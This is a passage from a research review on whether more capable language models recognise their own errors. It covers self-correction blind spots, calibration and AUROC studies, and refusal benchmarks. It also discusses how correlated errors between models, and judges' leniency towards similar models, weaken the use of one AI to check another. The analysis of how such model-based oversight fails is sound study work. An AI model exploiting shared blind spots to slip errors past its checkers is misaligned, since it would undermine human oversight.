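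| Type of error | In a user's message | In the model's own text | In its own text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths, planted mistakes | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Maths, genuine mistakes | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models could fix many of these errors when a user presented them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot.

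But the apparent author isn't the only difference between the two conditions. The model starts a new reply when the error is in a user's message, but when the error is in its own text, it continues a reply that may already look finished. In one example, the question is 1 + 1, the reply already reads "The answer is 3", and the model stops there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of continuing a reply, and so doesn't claim that authorship is the cause. The test also measures whether the model corrects the error, and a model that stopped without comment might still have called the answer wrong if someone had asked.

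Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests that stopping too early is a large part of the problem. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Such a word keeps the model from treating the reply as finished, and it also hints that something is wrong. Every question in the test contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

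Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers train models on. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths problems too, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

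A model's internal activity also differs between the two conditions. Tsui measured the average difference in Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was processing an error in its own text. This raised the share of planted school-maths errors that the model fixed from 2% to 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the model's activity in this direction, so adding the word seems to work in some other way.

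### Errors that the model really made

The blind-spot formula is useless for a model's own remaining errors. The model left all of them uncorrected, so the share fixed in its own text is always zero. The blind spot is therefore 100% for any model that can fix at least one of these errors when a user presents it. A model that could fix 5% of them would get the same score as one that could fix 80%.

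Tsui therefore reports only how often models fixed their own errors when the errors appeared in a user's message. Three small models fixed between 4% and 11%, depending on the model and the set of errors. These rates are far below those for planted errors. Qwen2.5 7B fixed 90% of the planted school-maths mistakes but only 6% of its own mistakes on another collection of maths problems, or 12.5% excluding olympiad-level problems.

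These models failed to fix about nine in ten of their own errors even when the errors seemed to come from someone else, so a particular difficulty with checking their own work can't be the main reason those errors remained. Some of the fixes they did make may have been lucky second attempts.

### Whether the blind spot grows with capability

The results for individual models don't suggest that stronger models have a larger blind spot. These are the figures for nine of the 14 models on genuine maths mistakes:

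| Model | Fixed in a user's message | Fixed in its own text | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |

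The blind spot shrank sharply between the first two Llama models and stayed the same between the two Qwen2.5 models. Among the Qwen3 models, it was largest in the middle-sized one.

Results for two of Anthropic's models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller average blind spot (41%) than Claude 3.5 Haiku (53%), an older and weaker model. But Sonnet did worse on the trivial questions, where it fixed only 43% of the errors in its own text and Haiku fixed 69%, though stopping too early matters most on that test.

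Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some fixed slightly more errors in their own text than in users' messages. Switching Qwen3 32B to its thinking mode raised the average share of errors it fixed in its own text from 4.5% to 89%. The blind spot has therefore probably shrunk as reasoning has become standard, so it is a poor explanation for any fall in the flag rate among newer models. A more plausible explanation is that models that correct themselves before answering leave harder errors behind.

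### Mistakes that different models share

A second model can catch errors that the writer misses, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike.

Measuring this requires an adjustment for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. For two models that are right half the time, chance agreement is only 50%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

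error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 if the errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 if the overlap is complete. But it treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they gave different answers. Goel and colleagues therefore designed a version for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA, which counts only agreement on the same option. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The formula is otherwise the same, with

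observed agreement = average chance that both models pick the same option,

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (number of options − 1).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. If both are 80% and every question has five options, chance agreement is 65%. An observed agreement of 72% would then give a CAPA of 0.07 ÷ 0.35, or 0.20.

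The researchers compared 130 models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both collections.

The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained ones.

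The adjustment for accuracy doesn't remove the effect of question difficulty, because it assumes that unrelated models make errors at random across all questions. Suppose two models always get 80 easy questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance on 20 hard ones. Both are 90% accurate, and they agree on about 90 of the 100 questions. Their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, even though their errors are related only because the same questions are hard for both. If stronger models make more of their errors on a small set of hard questions, their measured similarity could rise for this reason alone.

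Goel and colleagues checked whether shared difficulty was the main cause of the similarity between models by grouping questions by the share of models that got them right. If it were, similarity should have dropped among questions of about equal difficulty. Instead, average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, which is fairly good evidence against that explanation. But they averaged over models of all abilities, and the evidence would be more convincing if it showed that similarity still rises with capability within each level of difficulty.

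Wrong answer keys could also produce part of the trend. When two strong models both correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the formula counts their answers as a shared mistake.

The same study found that models are more lenient towards answers from similar models. Nine models judged free-text answers from a pool of 39 models without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). After controlling for the answering models' accuracy, the study still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 between similarity and the judge's score for every judge.

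In the most striking result from the crossed design, Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors. Both models come from the same developer, so Qwen2.5-72B may have missed some errors that it would have made itself. Detection dropped for nearly all checkers, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Pairing models from different families

People who use one model to check another often choose a checker from a different developer, in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They gave 15 open models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, true and false claims from five datasets. They called it false agreement when two models both accepted the same false claim. If one model accepts a share p₁ of the false claims and the other a share p₂, and their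 errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose one model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims and the other accepts 50. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept five of the same claims, and disagreement will expose 45 of the second model's 50 errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 25 of the same claims, and disagreement will expose only half of the second model's errors. In the worst case, the first model accepts all 50 claims that the second accepts, so disagreement exposes none of the second model's errors.

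The researchers took two readings from each model. One was the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes", and the other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true. When both methods labelled the same share of claims as true, both readings in a pair were wrong on 13.3% of the false claims for "Yes" probabilities, compared with 9.1% for probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the "Yes" probabilities.

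The comparison between families used two versions of the probe:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families clearly lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. With the second probe, both accepted false claims slightly more often.

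Two of the five families contained only one model each, so these models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and stayed at 8.4% with the second. When the researchers also matched the models by size, neither the lower correlation nor the small gain from mixing families was statistically clear.

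The formula shows why a lower correlation helps so little. If two models each accept 20% of the false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than a more different one. In the study, false agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it for a particular pair is safer than inferring it from who developed them.

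Part of the error that models share can be measured without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is false. The test misses the error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then as consistent as if they had accepted only the true one. After correcting for a general tendency to say "Yes", the researchers found that contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement between the models' "Yes" readings on three of the datasets.

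A model's internal activity can also contain information about an error that a second model shares and so wouldn't reveal by disagreeing. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 with the first probe, and using both models' internal activity worked no better than using the better model's alone. On datasets that the classifier hadn't seen in training, its AUROC fell to about 0.65.

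All of these results are for fixed claims that neither model had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's answers, as in Zhou's crossed design, but they didn't test this.

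## What comparisons across model sizes and generations find

Most researchers who have compared weaker and stronger models from the same family found that the stronger ones were better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones, or found no clear trend. If error recognition declined with capability, the stronger models should be worse at this. The results that look most like a decline come from refusals and forecasts, which measure error recognition less directly.

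### Larger models from the same family

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested question-answering models of up to 11 billion parameters and found that larger ones were usually more accurate and better calibrated. Research on image classifiers, however, had found that large modern networks were calibrated worse than small old ones.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested error recognition more directly in four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, without human feedback. Each model answered questions on subjects including trivia, arithmetic, school maths and programming, then saw its own answer and estimated the probability that it was true. Larger models were almost always better at judging their answers.

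The larger models improved even though their task was harder. A large model's answers were harder to sort into right and wrong than a small model's, for models of every size. Zhou and colleagues found much the same in a crossed experiment with newer models.

Kadavath and colleagues also suggest that self-evaluation was improving faster than the ability to answer, because keeping only the answers that models rated more than 50% likely to be correct raised accuracy more for larger models. This argument is weaker than the paper's others, since the imagined model that always flags 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones would show the same trend. Dropping its flagged answers adds 6 points if it is 5% accurate, 11 points at 10% and 21 points at 40%. The smallest models almost never solved the programming problems, so dropping flagged answers would add little to their accuracy.

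The researchers also trained the models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school maths. Larger models generally transferred the skill to new kinds of question better than smaller ones.

Newer small models give a mixed picture. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, gave six open models 700 factual questions and used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as its confidence:

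| Model | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.858 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 0.755 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 0.778 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 0.725 |

With 700 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The rise in Llama is therefore probably real, while the drop between the two larger Qwen3 models could be chance. The scores may also partly reflect how well the models distinguish obscure subjects from famous ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 89% of questions wrong about the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% wrong about the most popular quarter, so a model could get a respectable AUROC just by having low confidence on obscure subjects.

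In a larger set of models, AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rises with capability and then levels off. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, gave 48 models from 2023 and 2024 300 multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Within Llama 3.1, AUROC rose from 0.51 for the 8B model to 0.54 for the 70B and 0.59 for the 405B. Across the 44 models in the paper's results table, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.79.

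That correlation comes almost entirely from the weaker models, many of which did no better than chance at judging their answers. Among the 13 models with at least 60% accuracy, the correlation is about zero, and the highest AUROC is only 0.63. AUROC normally rises with accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so the best models could be slightly worse at using what they know even though their AUROC is flat. But each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.07, and the researchers left out the images that went with 138 of the questions, so even a good model may have had to guess at some of them.

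*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models and concluded that scale doesn't fix poor self-knowledge. Across Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, accuracy reportedly rose with size, but the "MIRROR gap", described as a measure of overconfidence, didn't shrink. However, the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on plain questions and its accuracy when it also has to bet points on its answer. The calculation doesn't include the size of the bet, so the gap would be the same whether a model bet a little or everything on its wrong answers.

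The paper's figures also conflict. In the main results, the three models' accuracy is 39%, 41% and 39%, which shows no overall rise. The main results also show a gain of 8.5 points from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, but an appendix reports 20.2. The paper is therefore very weak evidence about size in either direction.

### Newer models predicting their own success

Kadavath's finding led many people to expect steady progress. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also expected it but mostly didn't find it.

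The researchers first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, and most predicted their successes better than chance. The researchers then ordered the models within each family by their scores on general tests. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each higher-scoring model, and AUROC seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, so the improvement among Claude models may partly reflect catching up.

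A second experiment removed differences in accuracy. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve a programming task, choosing tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Its expected profit on each contract is

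½ × (share of solvable tasks it accepts − share of unsolvable tasks it accepts).

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, however well its confidence ranks the tasks, while a perfect judge earns 50 cents. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and it made money. Its AUROC hadn't improved, but greater caution let it use information it already had. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

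The third experiment came closest to testing error recognition. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting an answer. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they failed, so their AUROC improved early and then fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

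For four of the ten models, the final estimate was clearly better than the first at separating successes from failures. Models that solved more problems typically weren't better at telling the two apart. Stronger models could still be better at checking their work without having a higher AUROC if their failures were harder to recognise, as in Zhou's experiment.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) found that newer models tended to be better at recognizing questions they would get wrong. In a game, 17 models could answer each question themselves or pass it to a simulated teammate, after seeing how well the teammate did on 50 questions. Ackerman measured how closely a model's decisions to pass matched its errors on the same questions in an earlier test, adjusting for signs of difficulty that anyone could see in the question. The correlations were weak, at most about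 0.3 to 0.5, but they rose significantly with release date.

The adjustment for visible difficulty is a strength, but this kind of correlation also depends on accuracy. If the imagined model declined to answer 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 5% of the others, the correlation would be 0.51 at 30% accuracy, 0.61 at 70% and 0.32 at 98%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from newer models getting more questions right.

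In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. This tests whether a model can predict what it would have answered. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed this ability most convincingly, and the ranking of models differed from the first game. So self-knowledge may not be a single ability that rises or falls with capability.

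### High-confidence errors

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) compared models weakened in several ways, such as by substituting a smaller model, damaging part of the model's memory or cutting its reasoning short. Models with similar accuracy often differed dramatically in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence.

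If that is right, overconfidence might rise and then fall as a model learns a subject, so the more knowledgeable of two models could be either more or less overconfident than the other, depending on how much each had learned.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, provide recent numbers on high-confidence errors. They tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give each a probability instead of writing text, on 1,273 medical exam questions. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. From the counts of errors at high confidence, one can work out what happens if any probability below 90% counts as a flag:

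| Model | Accuracy | Flag rate | False-alarm rate | Silent errors per 100 answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 99% | 78% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| JEV | 88.3% | 90% | 23% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 81% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The more accurate models flag a smaller share of their errors. The weakest model flags almost all of its errors, but only because it flags most answers, including 78% of its right ones. The two stronger models are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′. The three models have different designs, so the table doesn't show what happens as one model improves.

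### Refusals and wrong answers

The most widely published figures on recent models come from tests that let a model decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 factual questions in 42 subjects. The instructions told models that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. The published accuracy, together with either the hallucination rate or the net score, is enough to work out the rest:

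| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Wrong as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

Among open models, accuracy rose clearly with size, but the share in the last column didn't consistently fall, so larger models weren't reliably better at declining to answer when they didn't know.

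Results for later Claude models don't move steadily in one direction. On the current version of the test, the share was 36% for Opus 4.8, 50% for Opus 5 and about 57% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.1 (about 12% compared with 31%), but it refuses a smaller share of the questions it can't answer correctly. However, the test changed between these two models' results.

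These are the best figures in favour of a decline, but like Li's, they lack a false-alarm rate, because nobody made the models answer the questions they had refused. Haiku 4.5 may have declined many questions it would have got right. A newer model may also refuse less often, as Mythos 5.1 does, without being any worse at detecting its errors.

### Forecasts of extreme outcomes

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a striking case in which stronger models do worse. They asked about 30 models to forecast quantities that were growing faster and faster, such as cases in an epidemic. Each forecast consisted of five numbers, from one that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The researchers then correlated the quality of the forecasts with each model's general capability, so a negative number means that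 stronger models did worse:

| What the models forecast | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest forecasts | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grew exponentially, then declined | −0.62 |
| Simulated series that grew in a straight line, then dropped | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
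| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

Stronger models were better at spotting exponential growth and extrapolated it further, so their highest estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. Their lowest estimates hardly changed.

The scoring rule penalizes such mistakes heavily. If the outcome is below a model's 90% estimate, the penalty is a tenth of the distance between them. When an epidemic ends with 200 daily cases, an estimate of 1,000 gets a penalty of 80 points and an estimate of 10,000 gets 980. On a yes-or-no question about whether cases will pass some level, the penalty under the Brier score is at most one point. On yes-or-no questions about the same strategy games, stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.45.

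Another problem with the real-world data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation is that the researchers chose periods when growth ended. This leaves out cases where predicting continued growth would have been correct, so it resembles building a test from questions that models got wrong. The measles data avoid this problem because they cover every usable season, and the correlation there is weaker. In a group of 23 models, it shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 when the researchers added one sentence to explain that the numbers described a communicable disease.

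Even if the finding holds up, it is closer to evidence about how models use doubts they already have than about whether they recognise a wrong answer. A model can't find the mistake by rereading its forecast, just as it couldn't with the life-expectancy guesses. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

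### Reasoning training

Reasoning training seems to help on some tests and not on others. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models matched their confidence to the difficulty of life-expectancy questions much better than chat models did. In Barkan's software experiment, reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC.

The most useful comparison is GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning, since the model is otherwise the same. Without reasoning, its confidence after submitting an answer separated successes from failures clearly better than its first estimate had. With a medium amount of reasoning, it was the only OpenAI model tested whose AUROC, a measure of this separation, didn't rise as it worked.

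These results may be compatible. The wording of each life-expectancy question shows how hard it is. In the software experiment, a model has to judge whether its own repair works, after a long series of steps that seemed sensible when it took them.

The gastroenterology exam shows how reasoning can improve calibration without improving discrimination. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the lowest calibration error of all the models, at 10.0 points compared with 14.8 for GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o's, while its average confidence was only 2.9 points higher. The 4.7-point difference between those gains nearly equals the 4.8-point reduction in calibration error. Its AUROC was slightly lower than GPT-4o's (0.58 compared with 0.60), but well within the margin of error.

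### Training from human feedback

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences, which can badly distort its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that this training made their models look very poorly calibrated, but that a single correction, setting the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

For a question with two options, the correction is

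corrected log-odds = original log-odds ÷ 2.5,

where log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. A probability of 99% becomes 86%, and one of 90% becomes 71%. The correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't change AUROC on such questions. On these tests, the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme, which is much easier to repair than a loss of information about which answers are wrong.

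Merrill and colleagues separated the effects of this kind of training from those of size by testing Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, with and without Meta's further training. Long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics got worse with size and with further training, and were worst with both. Further training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It didn't do this on series that grew in a straight line without a drop. Meta's further training includes more than human feedback, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

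Training can also change how a model acts on its uncertainty. In Ackerman's game, some models seemed to have learned a bias against passing questions to the teammate. Such a model would flag few of its errors even if it could identify them.

### Sorting the results by their controls

The table groups the results by whether they support a decline in error recognition, with the better-controlled studies first in each group:

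| Result | Study | Main controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a decline | Kadavath and colleagues | One family, the same questions, and answers from models of other sizes | Old, weak models |
| Against a decline | Ackerman | Visible difficulty | The correlation depends on accuracy |
| Against a decline | Asaria and colleagues, Llama | One family, the same questions, AUROC | Three small models, with obscure and famous subjects mixed |
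| Against a decline, then flat | Naderi and colleagues | The same questions, AUROC | Only 300 questions, some without their images |
| No clear trend | Barkan and colleagues | AUROC, and one experiment with success fixed at 50% | Mostly predictions made before an answer exists |
| No clear trend | Asaria and colleagues, Qwen3 | One family, the same questions, AUROC | Three small models |
| No clear trend | Wang | One family | The gap doesn't measure confidence |
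| Possible decline | Merrill and colleagues | Size separated from further training | Forecasts rather than answers |
| Possible decline | Omniscience results for recent Claude models | The same questions within each version of the test | No false-alarm rate |

The studies that directly compare right and wrong answers mostly provide evidence against a general decline in error awareness. Cacioli's four-model comparison at first seemed to show a decline, but it no longer reliably does after a correction to its grader.

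But most of this evidence comes from models that got a fifth to three-quarters of the questions wrong, so it would barely show a decline in error recognition that appears only above 90% accuracy. The published evidence on models that accurate is mainly refusal rates and small tests. Neither can distinguish a model that has become worse at recognizing errors from one whose errors are harder to recognize or one that is more willing to answer.

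## A test that could separate the explanations

A falling flag rate has several possible causes, and separating them requires a study that varies each one independently. In the closest study so far, a crossed experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's right and wrong answers. To settle the question, researchers would also need models from a single family, an audited answer key and many more errors from the strongest models.

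### Models that differ mainly in capability

Developers use different data and training methods, so the models should come from one developer and one family. Successive sizes are the obvious choice, but checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, are another option. Checkpoints from one training run have the same size and design and differ mainly in how much training they have had. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*.

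Public checkpoints have drawbacks, though. The largest model in that study had 65 billion parameters. All six were trained only to predict text, so researchers would have to measure their confidence by the probability they assign to the word "True", as Kadavath and colleagues did. Models with further training can state whether an answer is correct, but that training may change how willing they are to flag an answer, so it should be the same for every model size. Each model should also use a fixed amount of reasoning, ideally once with little and once with a lot, because extra reasoning changes which errors remain.

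### Auditing the answer key

The physics audits showed that checking only the questions strong models fail misses many bad questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analyzed 114 models' answers to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they compared the assumption that a strong enough model would always match the recorded answer with the assumption that it never would. The second assumption fitted the data better for 874 questions.

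GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' judgments, rated 81% of these suspicious questions (about 710) as mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest (about 550). An audit of only the suspicious questions would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the bad ones.

The method can also flag a question whose key is right, if weaker models guess at random and stronger ones all pick the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat their results as a list for people to review. A study of error recognition needs to keep these convincing errors. The list is also less reliable with fewer models. Of the 100 most suspicious questions, 98% were mislabelled when the method used all 114 models, 85% when it used 15 and 71% when it used seven. Researchers testing five sizes of one family would have to include other models' answers in the audit.

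Medical researchers face a similar problem in some cancer-screening trials, where only people whose first test was negative get the second one. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, point out that the second test's measured accuracy may then differ from its accuracy if everyone took it. Zhou and colleagues also graded maths answers in stages. Their later graders rechecked only the answers that the first program couldn't read or had marked wrong, so any wrong answers it had accepted still counted as right.

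The audit should therefore cover every answer that the grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. A random sample of questions alone is too imprecise. If nine of 300 randomly chosen questions have wrong keys, the true rate of wrong keys could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%. For a model that is truly right 98% of the time, between 41% and 73% of its apparent errors would then be false.

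### Repeated answers and verdicts

Each model should answer each question many times, perhaps 40. The share of right answers estimates the model's chance of success on that question, with a standard error of about 7 points when the true chance is 70%.

Every model then checks a random sample of each model's answers, including its own, both right and wrong, and gives a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The verdicts on right answers provide the false-alarm rate, which was missing from Li's study. Measuring it takes little data, since 1,000 right answers are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 points.

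Researchers should count missing verdicts separately. When a checker in Zhou's experiment ran out of space before reaching a verdict, the researchers counted this as half an acceptance. That would pull a verbose checker's flag rate towards 50%.

### Two ways to match difficulty

Comparing two models on the same questions keeps the topic, wording and recorded answer the same, but the questions may still be harder for one model than the other. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with problems that every writer had failed at least once. A weak model might fail such a problem in 60 of 64 attempts, while a strong model that normally solves it fails only once. The models' wrong answers may also differ in how convincing they are.

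The other way is to compare the models on questions where each has the same chance of success, such as 70%. Both models then face questions near the limit of their ability. But the strong model's questions are harder, and they may also cover different subjects and have more incorrect answer keys.

Matching only the average success rate isn't enough. Psychologists often equalise people's accuracy by making the task harder throughout an experiment when someone does well and easier when they do badly. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found that this inflates many measures of insight, including AUROC and the M-ratio, compared with using a single difficulty level. *Measuring metacognitive performance* attributes this to the mix of easy and hard trials, which can also differ between groups. For example, if patients' concentration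 varies more than other people's, the procedure will give them a wider range of difficulty.

The same could happen with language models. Suppose one model has a 70% chance of success on every question, while another has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest. Both are right 70% of the time. If each model's confidence depends only on how hard the question is, the first has an AUROC of 0.50 and the second 0.80, although neither model's confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Researchers should therefore match questions individually.

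The study should use both kinds of matching, because each controls for something the other doesn't. A decline under both would be much harder to explain by difficulty.

### Regression to the mean in the matching

Researchers can only estimate a model's true chance of success on a question from its record over a limited number of attempts. When they match questions on that record, regression to the mean returns. If a strong model gets a question right only seven times out of ten, bad luck is probably part of the reason, because the model does better on most questions.

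If a model's true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for percentages, then

average true rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × the model's overall average,

where w = n ÷ (n + s), n is the number of attempts per question, and s is small when the model nearly always or nearly never succeeds on most questions. Suppose s is 2, the weak model averages 60% and the strong one 95%. On questions that each got right seven times out of ten, the weak model's true rate is about 68% and the strong model's about 74%. The questions look matched but are really easier for the strong model. Its errors on them are more likely to be occasional slips, which are easier to notice, so the mismatch could hide a real loss of error recognition.

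More attempts reduce the gap, from about 6 points with ten attempts to 3 points with 20 and 1 point with 64.

This problem has misled researchers before. A team built a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and matched the new photos to the old ones by the share of people who agreed with each label, with only about ten people judging each photo. Image classifiers were still 11.7 points less accurate on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that when 40 people judged each photo, agreement was lower for the new photos (81%) than for the old ones (85%). Correcting for the noisy matching left only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

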